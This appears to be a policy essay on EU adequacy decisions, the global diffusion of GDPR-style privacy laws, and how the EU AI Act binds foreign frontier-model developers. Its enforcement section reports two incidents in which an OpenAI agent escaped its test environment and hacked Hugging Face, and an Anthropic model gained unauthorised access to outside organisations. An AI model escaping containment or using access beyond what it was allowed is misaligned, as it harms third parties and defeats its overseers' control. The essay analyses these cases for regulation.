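On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which allows the president to dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason. In its 2023 decision, the Commission had described the FTC as independent and stated that the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A month later Talus (2026), the chair of the EDPB, pointed this out to the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* and asked it to assess the consequences closely. Schrems's organisation, noyb, went further in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), counting 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and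 calling for its orderly withdrawal.

Officials on both sides have played down the ruling. Greenstein said in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, said an assessment was under way and the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework. The law firm Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) calls repeal unlikely, given how often the Commission had declared the United States adequate despite objections from regulators and judges. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by 19 November.

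Christakis and colleagues argue that the ruling does not affect the review court, because the Supreme Court struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the executive itself limited the removal of the review court's judges. The three are defending a kind of design they had proposed, but the distinction is sound. noyb objects that a president can change an executive order at any moment. Repealing the regulation is harder because it requires a public, reasoned procedure, which would at least give the Commission some warning.

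The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US agency that examines counterterrorism surveillance, is in worse condition. Biden's order gives it a part in checking the new safeguards, but in 2025 President Trump forced out its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, so its staff now publish reports under a special policy, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In July 2026 Williams met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's "continuing role" in the framework, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

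Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May 2025. The appeals court in Washington suspended that judgment (D.C. Circuit, 2025) and later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) still urged the court to side with the board. Max Noll's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) notes the dismissed members' claim that Trump violated the executive order meant to bind him. If they are right, the review court's judges have less protection in practice than the written rules provide.

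Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main surveillance statute, lets agencies obtain foreigners' messages from American communications and cloud companies. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Congress is debating whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill and whether agencies should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, a requirement that would not protect Europeans.

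### Real influence or a privilege of size

American surveillance rules have changed in ways that are hard to explain without European pressure. In 2015 the Court of Justice found that Europeans had no remedy against US surveillance, and the next year the United States created an Ombudsperson for them. In 2020 the court objected that the Ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the agencies. Two years later the United States created a body with binding powers and judges protected from removal. The US government had little domestic reason to let foreigners challenge its spying, and each reform addressed the latest judgment almost point by point. The safeguards also protect data that companies send under contract clauses.

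Ordinary commercial privacy shows much less sign of European influence. Japan amended a law that covers its own citizens, whereas the United States only let companies that wanted European data make promises about how they would handle it. American shoppers gained no general right over what American stores do with their data. CEPA's *US Supreme Court Jeopardizes Transatlantic Data Deal* describes European-style federal legislation as unlikely even now. Canada's adequacy decision is also limited to commercial organisations, but Canadian privacy law binds those organisations whether they volunteer or not.

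The Commission would probably not do all this for a small country. After each annulment it negotiated a replacement, although it could have left companies to use contracts. Its first review of the current framework, in 2024, concluded that US authorities had put the necessary elements in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. No smaller country without a general privacy law offers a close comparison, so the favouritism is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because European businesses depend heavily on American cloud providers and would suffer if data transfers were really interrupted.

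Schwartz, who defends the Commission's flexibility, uses the United States and Japan as his main cases. He argues that the EU used the adequacy requirement as leverage and then accepted an arrangement that suited a different legal system. This describes well how officials designed the schemes. However, Schwartz was writing in 2019, and the largest American concession came after the Court of Justice had struck down the arrangement that European negotiators had accepted. The Commission's willingness to compromise explains why American companies kept their access, but the court's judgments explain most of the change in redress for surveillance.

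### Recognising companies, and losing recognition overnight

Recognition can cover individual companies instead of whole countries. This is quick, because a company can sign up without waiting for its legislature to pass a law, but it also weakens the case for passing one. The American companies with the most to gain from European data already have access to it, so they have less reason to lobby Congress for a general privacy law.

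An AI scheme could work the same way. A government that controls access to frontier models might grant it to any foreign hospital that promises to report incidents and restrict who uses the model. A hospital in Accra could join even if Ghana had no AI law, and Ghana's government might then see no need to pass one. Someone would have to enforce the hospital's promises, as the FTC enforces those of American companies. The hospital could not make promises for Ghana's police or intelligence services, and Safe Harbor was struck down because of the same gap.

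The American cases also show how suddenly recognition can end. Companies survived both annulments because they could fall back on contract clauses, which already cover most transfers from the EU to the United States. Christakis and colleagues note that this fallback would still work if a court annulled the current framework over the FTC's loss of independence. A ruling against the surveillance safeguards would be far more serious, since contract clauses depend on them too. In the case of AI, a hospital that had built its diagnosis system around one model might have no fallback if recognition of that model's safety rules ended.

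Ending judicial review would make recognition more stable, but the courts did more than any other institution to enforce the standard. They struck down two adequacy decisions that the Commission had left in place, after challenges by a single Facebook user. A safer arrangement would keep judicial review and include a transition period from the start, so that a hospital whose supplier lost recognition would have perhaps a year to replace the supplier's model.

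## Countries that copied European privacy law without an adequacy decision

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law, according to the latest of the surveys that most researchers use (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Thirty of them are in the European Economic Area, where the GDPR applies. Of the other 142 or so, almost nine in ten have no adequacy decision, since the European Commission has recognised only sixteen countries and territories. In a separate count, Simpson found a similar total of 179 out of 240 jurisdictions with privacy laws (*Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*).

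Sweden passed the first national privacy law in 1973. By 2012, when the Commission proposed the GDPR, 81 countries had one, according to CNIL's *The European model*. The pace has since risen. Greenleaf counted 5.4 new countries a year from 2020, compared with 3.3 a year over the whole period. More than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America enacted laws in the GDPR's first five years, according to Swift's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* (2023). That is more than Greenleaf's rate implies, probably because Swift included countries that replaced an older law.

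The GDPR therefore cannot have prompted the first law in nearly half of these countries, but its predecessor, the 1995 directive, might have. Greenleaf compared 39 laws from outside Europe and found 32 of them very similar to the directive, which already included an adequacy test.

The gap between 142 laws and sixteen decisions does not show why countries passed the laws, because a government may copy European law in the hope of a decision and then fail to get one or wait years for it. But by Saluste's count, only fifteen countries had held adequacy talks by January 2021, when well over a hundred had laws. Most governments whose main goal was adequacy would presumably have asked for it, although some small ones may have held back because they expected the Commission to give them low priority.

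### Brazil, Kenya, Turkey and Vietnam

Brazil passed its General Data Protection Law in August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR took effect. The law closely resembles the GDPR. It lets Brazilians see, correct, delete and move their data, requires companies to have one of a fixed list of legal grounds for using it, and applies to foreign companies that serve people in Brazil. But Brazil's Justice Ministry had published a first draft for comment in 2010, before the European Commission proposed the GDPR. By 2018, the bill's supporters were citing data trade with Europe, Brazil's application to join the OECD, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

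The prospect of an adequacy decision probably mattered more after Brazil's privacy law had passed. The president vetoed the part that created a regulator, then set one up inside his own office, where it was hardly independent. Brazil made the regulator formally autonomous in 2022. It received its adequacy decision in January 2026, after the EDPB had noted that Brazilian law closely followed the GDPR, as eucrim reported. Domestic campaigners also wanted an independent regulator, but preparing an adequacy bid gave the government a strong reason to agree with them.

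*The effects on local innovation arising from replicating the GDPR* (2023) argues that Western firms captured most of the economic benefit when Brazil copied the GDPR, because they were better at selling privacy technology there. The paper proposes making companies buy some of that technology locally.

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in November 2019. The act has a European-style list of legal grounds for processing data, requires impact assessments for risky projects, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches and limits sending data abroad. It also implements the right to privacy in Kenya's 2010 constitution, and it passed while opponents were challenging the government's national digital identity scheme in court. Officials presented it as a law that met European standards and would attract technology investment. Talks on adequacy began only in 2024, according to Capital FM's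 *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026), so European standards were useful to Kenya as a signal to investors years before those talks.

Turkey passed its law in March 2016, about a month before the EU adopted the GDPR. Turkish legislators copied the directive that the GDPR was about to replace, so passing Europe's next adequacy test was probably not their main aim. Turkey was a candidate for EU membership, and the Commission had made a data protection law one of its conditions for letting Turks visit Europe without a visa. Europe was therefore offering a material reward other than adequacy, though Turkey has received neither visa-free travel nor an adequacy decision. Zhang cites a 2020 study of the Turkish legislation by Akcali Gur, who puts more weight on the EU's influence over its neighbours' norms.

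Albania's parliament passed a privacy law in December 2024 that states that it is aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank that maps such laws. Albania hopes to join the EU, and member states do not need an adequacy decision.

Vietnam passed its Personal Data Protection Law in 2025. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, compared it with the laws of five other Southeast Asian countries. They found that governments in the region readily copied European rules on consent and individual rights but disagreed about how to design the regulator and whether data must stay in the country. Vietnam also included AI rules in the law, and Le and colleagues link its choices to national plans for digital transformation and security.

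Vietnam would struggle to get an adequacy decision because the Commission requires an independent regulator, and Vietnam's privacy law is enforced by the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Le and colleagues point out that the Schrems II judgment created a further obstacle for Southeast Asian states whose security laws give officials wide access to data. China is an even clearer case. Creemers, cited by Zhang, found that China took much of the GDPR's consumer protection but rejected the principle behind it, that privacy is a fundamental right. Neither government can have had much hope of adequacy, so both must have had another reason to copy the European text.

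### Bradford's account applied to privacy

Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect offers an explanation for this copying that does not depend on adequacy decisions. A company may already follow the GDPR worldwide because treating European users separately would cost more. It may then ask its own government for a similar law so that local competitors bear the same costs.

Whether a company applies one privacy standard worldwide depends largely on how hard it is to separate users by jurisdiction. Facebook pledged to extend GDPR standards to its global operations after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but *The European General Data Protection Regulation* notes that the pledge might not cover all of those operations or take effect immediately. The company was also trying to win back its users' trust, so the pledge is weak evidence about the cost of running two systems.

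The legal scholar Frankenreiter tested Bradford's theory on a larger group. As he explained in ProMarket, he collected the privacy policies of about 700 US online services every week for two years and looked for changes around the date the GDPR took effect. He concluded that the effect the theory predicts was largely missing from data privacy. A privacy policy is only a company's description of its conduct, but the result suggests that many services can treat Europeans differently without great expense. That weakens the theory's explanation for why companies would lobby for European-style laws at home.

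The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that campaigns against European-style digital rules, argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that the Brussels effect is a form of coercion. On this view, countries that depend on trade with Europe have little choice but to copy its rules. The argument fits Turkey and perhaps Kenya, but it fits China badly and does not explain why governments copied parts of European law that trade did not require. Siegmann and Anderljung found many such provisions and attribute the copying partly to the spread of the idea that data privacy is a human right.

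One example comes from a 2012 study, in which 28 of 33 privacy laws restricted the export of personal data, as European law does. This example is weaker than it looks, because a country that wants an adequacy decision has good reason to include such a restriction. The Commission worries about data being sent on to a third country.

### Studies that try to separate the motives

If governments copy a law without waiting to see how it works elsewhere, they are probably not learning from experience. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, used this idea on a set of 148 laws. They measured how much wording each pair of laws shared. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, is

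distance = 1 − (shared text elements ÷ all distinct elements in either law)

If two laws each contain 100 short strings of text and share 50 of them, they have 150 distinct strings in total, so their distance is 1 − 50/150, or about 0.67. The scale runs from 0 for identical laws to 1 for laws with nothing in common. A second measure, cosine distance, uses the same scale but compares the texts differently. Pairs of older laws with a known history help to interpret the scores.

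| Pair of laws | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948, a known copy | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| The US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's of 1710, a known influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| A US and a German tax provision, unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |
| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 | 0.386 |

Two data protection laws picked at random are slightly more alike than the first American copyright act and the British law it was modelled on, and data protection laws have become more similar over time. However, McNicholas and Crum found that countries copied their neighbours more than they copied the GDPR directly. For example, Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda both let organisations process data "to administer justice", whereas Zambia and Zimbabwe have a broader public interest ground.

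McNicholas and Crum concluded from the speed of copying that emulation explains many of the new laws better than learning does. In their most similar pairs of laws, the second came an average of 3.5 years after the first. The equivalent gap was more than eight years for US gaming compacts and at least 28 years for bills of rights. Periods without new laws also made up only 13.5 per cent of the time for data protection, compared with 75.7 per cent for gaming compacts.

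This is good evidence that governments did not wait to learn from other countries' results, but it does not show that they were emulating others. A government that wants an adequacy decision, or fears losing call-centre work to a neighbour, also has no reason to wait. The regional pattern is more informative. McNicholas and Crum expect laws to converge most where economic pressure, including adequacy, drives adoption. Governments under that pressure should stay close to the European text, against which the Commission will judge their laws, but many drafters apparently worked from a neighbour's version.

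Zhang examined Japan and Singapore in more depth. Both are rich and closely tied to Europe by trade, but Japan's law moved much closer to the European model. Zhang compared their legislation from the 1990s to the 2020s across six types of provision, then traced the diplomacy and domestic politics behind each change. Zhang found that socialisation was the main mechanism in Japan, where European influence grew steadily, and that competition was the main one in Singapore, where European influence stayed fairly weak. But Zhang counts bilateral dialogues as a sign of socialisation, and adequacy talks are bilateral dialogues, so some of the effect in Japan may be a response to the prospect of an adequacy decision.

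*The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024), which covers the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, gives more weight to domestic problems. Drafters in these countries used the GDPR as a template, but the demand for legislation came largely from rapid digitalisation and growing threats to data security. If a leak of customer records causes an outcry, for example, a minister who needs a law quickly can take tested wording from the GDPR.

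This study describes such a process as learning, while McNicholas and Crum would call it imitation unless the minister had first examined results abroad. Their disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. Two master's theses also differ. Gomes found that competition and learning mattered more than emulation in Laos, Singapore and Thailand, and Hu found that economic pressure mattered more than attraction in Japan and the United States. Hu's cases are among the EU's largest trading partners, where adequacy should matter most.

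### The size of the reward

*Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) estimated how adequacy decisions affect trade. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their sizes and the distance between them, to test whether countries with a decision traded more than expected. The data covered thirteen decisions and ended in 2018, before Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom received theirs. Digital trade was 6 to 14 per cent higher after a decision, even accounting for trade agreements.

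The two adequacy decisions for the United States account for most of that increase, and without them the effect is not statistically significant. Kenya or Uruguay therefore cannot assume that its trade with Europe will grow by a tenth.

Smaller countries may gain indirectly from adequacy decisions. Ferracane and colleagues found that countries with decisions also traded more with one another, perhaps because an American company handling European data finds it simpler to hire a contractor in another approved country. They compared Argentina and New Zealand with weighted combinations of similar countries that had no decision, and both did better than their comparison group. Argentina's gain came from trade with the United States, and New Zealand's from trade with other approved countries. Governments would have had trouble predicting either gain before they passed their privacy laws, so these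 gains are a poor explanation for why they passed them.

### Convention 108 and trade agreements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108, a treaty on data protection, for signature in 1981. Countries that join must put its principles into their own law, and countries outside Europe may join. Uruguay did so in 2013, and Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco followed. Of these eight, only Uruguay and Argentina have adequacy decisions. Turkey signed the treaty in 1981 but ratified it only in 2016, the year it passed its privacy law.

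Joining the Council of Europe's Convention 108 can help a country that wants an adequacy decision, because under the GDPR's preamble the Commission should take membership into account. Membership also brings recognition of its own. Mauritius's regulator has described the GDPR as a benchmark for countries that want to keep their international credibility, according to PYMNTS's *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*. *External Dimensions of EU Data Protection Law* (Petti, 2025) describes how EU law shapes the convention through amendments, so a country that follows the treaty may import EU rules without dealing with the Commission.

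Petti identifies trade agreements as another channel, and Le and colleagues find the same in Southeast Asia. Not all of these agreements involve Europe. The CPTPP, a trade pact among mostly Pacific countries, requires its members to have a legal framework for personal data, but a framework far weaker than the GDPR would meet that requirement. Such a treaty can explain why a country passes a privacy law, but not why it copies the GDPR.

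Copied laws can also create pressure on other countries to adopt similar ones. Chander and Schwartz found that more than sixty countries outside the EU, including Brazil, now judge whether other countries' privacy laws are adequate. A software company in Paraguay might therefore want a European-style law at home mainly because it has customers in Brazil.

### Laws without a working regulator

A government that copies a privacy law for the sake of its reputation may pass the statute without funding enforcement, because passing a law costs less than paying investigators. Ecuador passed its privacy law in 2021 and Indonesia in 2022, but Simpson lists both among the countries that only recently introduced an agency to interpret and enforce such a law. Kenya's first data commissioner took office a year after the country passed its act. Thailand passed its law in 2019 but postponed most of it until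 June 2022.

More than a dozen countries also copied the EU's directive on defective products, but Siegmann and Anderljung found little evidence of lawsuits under the copies. They also found few lawsuits under the original, with barely a hundred court decisions across the EU in its first fifteen years. A government may therefore have copied a law sincerely even if the law is rarely used.

Counts of privacy laws don't measure regulators' budgets or staff, so a country whose regulator has three employees counts the same as one whose regulator has three hundred. Comparable figures on staffing and fines across the 172 countries would be far more useful than another count of laws.

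Defenders of these laws reply that institutions take time to build. Japan's regulator gained serious powers twelve years after the country's first privacy act. Kenya's commissioner fined a school in 2023 for publishing photographs of pupils without their parents' consent. Cullen International (2026) compared fourteen jurisdictions, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, and highlighted enforcement cases against Google, Meta and TikTok. Regulators in Asia and the Pacific are gaining stronger enforcement powers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Cross Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region* (2026). Greenleaf, in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new ones.

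These examples make the delay argument plausible for middle-income countries with large digital markets, but they are much weaker evidence for poorer ones. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* lists Cameroon, Ethiopia and Malawi as having passed laws in 2024, and it is too early to know whether they will set up working regulators. The prospect of an adequacy decision might help, since the Commission requires an effective regulator as well as a statute, but only in countries that are seriously trying to meet the adequacy standard.

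### How much adequacy explains

The number of countries known to have sought an adequacy decision gives a rough starting point for estimating how many passed privacy laws to get one. Saluste's fifteen included the United States, which has no general privacy law. The other fourteen, plus the United Kingdom, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya, make eighteen, or about one in eight of the 142 countries outside the European Economic Area. This count includes some countries that legislated for other reasons, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, which passed their first privacy laws before the 1995 directive existed. It surely also misses some governments that hoped for adequacy but never reached formal talks.

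Adequacy was the main reason for an estimated one in ten first privacy laws outside the area, with a plausible range of one in twenty to one in five. It was probably a supporting reason in more countries, perhaps a third, where ministers could cite European data flows alongside a constitutional right, a recent scandal or a neighbour's new law. These figures are judgements, because no study here shows what the same governments would have done without an adequacy test. It is much more certain that adequacy explains only a minority of first laws, because otherwise dozens of governments must have legislated to gain an adequacy decision they never requested.

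Adequacy explains much more about how a law changes later than about why a country adopts it. Japan wrote special rules for European data during its negotiations, and Brazil gave its regulator autonomy before receiving a decision. A recognition test for AI rules might work the same way. It might improve the laws of a few countries with much to gain, while most others copied a respected text, or a neighbour's version of it, for their own reasons. Privacy drafters had such a text from 1981, long before anyone offered a reward for using it.

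## The EU AI Act: rules that bind foreign developers without a recognition test

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, shown as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. The EU imports most of the frontier models it uses, and it chose to regulate their foreign developers directly instead of assessing the laws of their home countries.

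### Duties on the most capable models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. The Act requires their developers to document how the models work, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). This gives the Commission someone within its reach who holds the documents and responds to its requests.

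Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may change the threshold as technology develops, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate. That power will matter more as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation.

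Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office (the Commission department that enforces these rules) and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also protect the model and the equipment that runs it from theft and attack.

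### The Code of Practice

These duties are loosely defined. For example, "up-to-date methods" could mean a week of testing or six months. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Only its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk; the other two cover transparency and copyright.

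Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety and security framework for the whole company. The framework describes the risks the company will look for, the level at which each becomes unacceptable and the safeguards it will add as its models approach that level. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

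The developer then applies its framework to each new model and sends the AI Office a model report, normally before release. For example, a framework might rule out releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The report would describe the tests for that ability, the results, the safeguards and any findings by outside evaluators, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

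Most leading American developers signed the code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing a code of practice has limited legal effect. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, says that the codes do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Developers may still rely on a code to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

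### What Article 39 recognises

The Act does provide for one kind of mutual recognition. Some AI products need a certificate from a "notified body", an assessor approved by a European government. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 39* lets assessors from other countries do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU. They must meet the same requirements as European assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under the preamble, reproduced by Springlex, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. With such an agreement, a laboratory in Toronto could certify a face-recognition system for sale in Europe.

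Article 39 covers only high-risk AI systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that sorts job applicants. A frontier model needs no certificate from a notified body before its release, so the Toronto laboratory would have none to issue. For high-risk systems, the laboratory would test against European requirements, so its certificates would be equally valid whether Canada had strict AI rules or none.

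The clause will matter little for some time, even for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk requirements until December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

Two other clauses contain the word "adequate". Article 2 exempts foreign police and courts that use AI under a cooperation agreement with the EU, if their country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Article 78, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Neither clause releases a developer from any duty, but the second could help a country that imports AI. With such an arrangement, a Kenyan regulator might learn what a developer had told the AI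 Office about a model used in Kenyan hospitals.

In 2026, European legislators added an equivalence rule to the AI Act, but it covers only EU product laws. The Commission can now lift particular high-risk requirements where one of those laws gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by August 2027. The amendments did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the duties for systemic-risk models.

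The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no provision that lets the AI Office accept a foreign regulator's supervision of a frontier model in place of its own. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models, so even the French and German regulators cannot supervise them.

A developer that has not signed the code could still submit the safety framework it wrote for California as part of its alternative means of compliance, and the AI Office might find it good enough. But European officials would judge the document themselves, and an endorsement from California would not bind them. In the other direction, Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* points out that a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily use an evaluation report written for the AI Office.

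### Why copying the Act earns no access

The GDPR also binds foreign companies directly, but it adds a restriction on data exports that an adequacy decision can lift. The AI Act has no comparable restriction, so a model can enter Europe from any country if its developer complies.

The AI Act gives other governments no material incentive to pass a similar law. If Kenya copied it, Kenyan hospitals would still buy the same models on the same terms, and a Kenyan start-up selling a model in Germany would have the same duties as before. If the United States copied it, OpenAI would still have to give the AI Office a model report. Governments would also face little pressure from trade rivals, since a neighbour that copied the Act would win no European business. The remaining ways for the Act to spread are learning, emulation and socialisation, which probably produced many of the privacy laws too.

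The Act may give importing countries less reason to legislate, because they benefit from it without copying it. A developer that fixes a dangerous flaw before launching a model in Europe will usually sell the corrected model in Kenya too.

This protection has gaps. Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so a developer could overlook a flaw that appears mainly in Swahili. The Act also doesn't require the developer to report incidents to the Kenyan government. Kenya would need its own law, or a promise from the developer, to get those reports.

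### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

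Eight days later, a further regulation took effect. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules on how a developer must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to test it. The Commission can now demand access by law, whereas Singapore had to negotiate a memorandum with Anthropic to co-operate on evaluations.

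The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

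Two incidents then gave the AI Office its first difficult cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

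On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told them that the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

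Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In the first four months of enforcement, the Commission has therefore sent foreign developers many questions but opened no formal case against either company.

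The AI Office is also small. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Few importing countries could assemble even that many specialists, so they have good reason to rely on the AI Office's work. A country could accept the AI Office's published findings in its own law without an agreement, but the most useful material is in confidential model reports.

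### The dispute over the research exemption

The Act may not cover the break-ins, which happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

Huxiu combines this exclusion with two other definitions. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use. On a strict reading, the duties to test, secure and report begin only then. A company could therefore keep a dangerous model in its laboratory for a year without any obligation to the AI Office.

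Other lawyers think the Act may also reach models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an internal research model had the largest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models even if the company never releases them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways of reading Article 2 to include internal models, and tests each against the research exceptions.

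The European Commission's guidance supports part of this argument. According to its *General FAQ*, the rules can apply to a model its developer uses in internal processes, if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its chatbot would have trouble claiming the model was still only research.

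A model that exists only inside a test is a harder case. The Commission could argue that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger if the company later sold the model, or another version from the same training run, in Europe, but weak if the model was experimental and no customer ever used it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open, and a court may have to settle it.

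An importing country that copied the Act would copy this uncertainty too. It would also have little practical chance of inspecting a test in a Californian data centre, whereas the developer's home government can send inspectors. Recognition of foreign supervision would therefore be most useful for activity before release, where the Act's reach is least certain.

### Forecasts of an AI Brussels effect

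In 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies would apply parts of it worldwide and that some governments would copy parts of it. Their forecast mainly concerned high-risk systems, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added those rules during the legislative negotiations.

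South Korea and Vietnam have since passed laws that, like the AI Act, regulate AI as a product that might be unsafe, and similar laws have been proposed in Canada and Brazil, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). The similarity does not prove that these countries copied the Act, since product-safety law is much older. It is also weak evidence about the spread of the frontier rules, because a country can divide AI uses into risk categories without requiring anyone to evaluate a frontier model.

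The effect on companies is easier to see but also hard to attribute to the EU. A signatory that writes a company-wide safety framework will probably apply it to the model it sells everywhere. But Anthropic and OpenAI both published such frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The Code of Practice made an existing practice more detailed and gave a regulator the right to ask about it. That is a real change, but the companies also influenced the EU.

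Europe's delays have made the Act a less attractive model. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be appointed, according to the amending regulation. The European Parliament approved that regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, European Parliament, 2026). A ministry in Jakarta or Bogotá could reasonably wait to see whether the EU can make these rules work. The frontier rules stayed on schedule, so the delay is weaker evidence of whether they can work.

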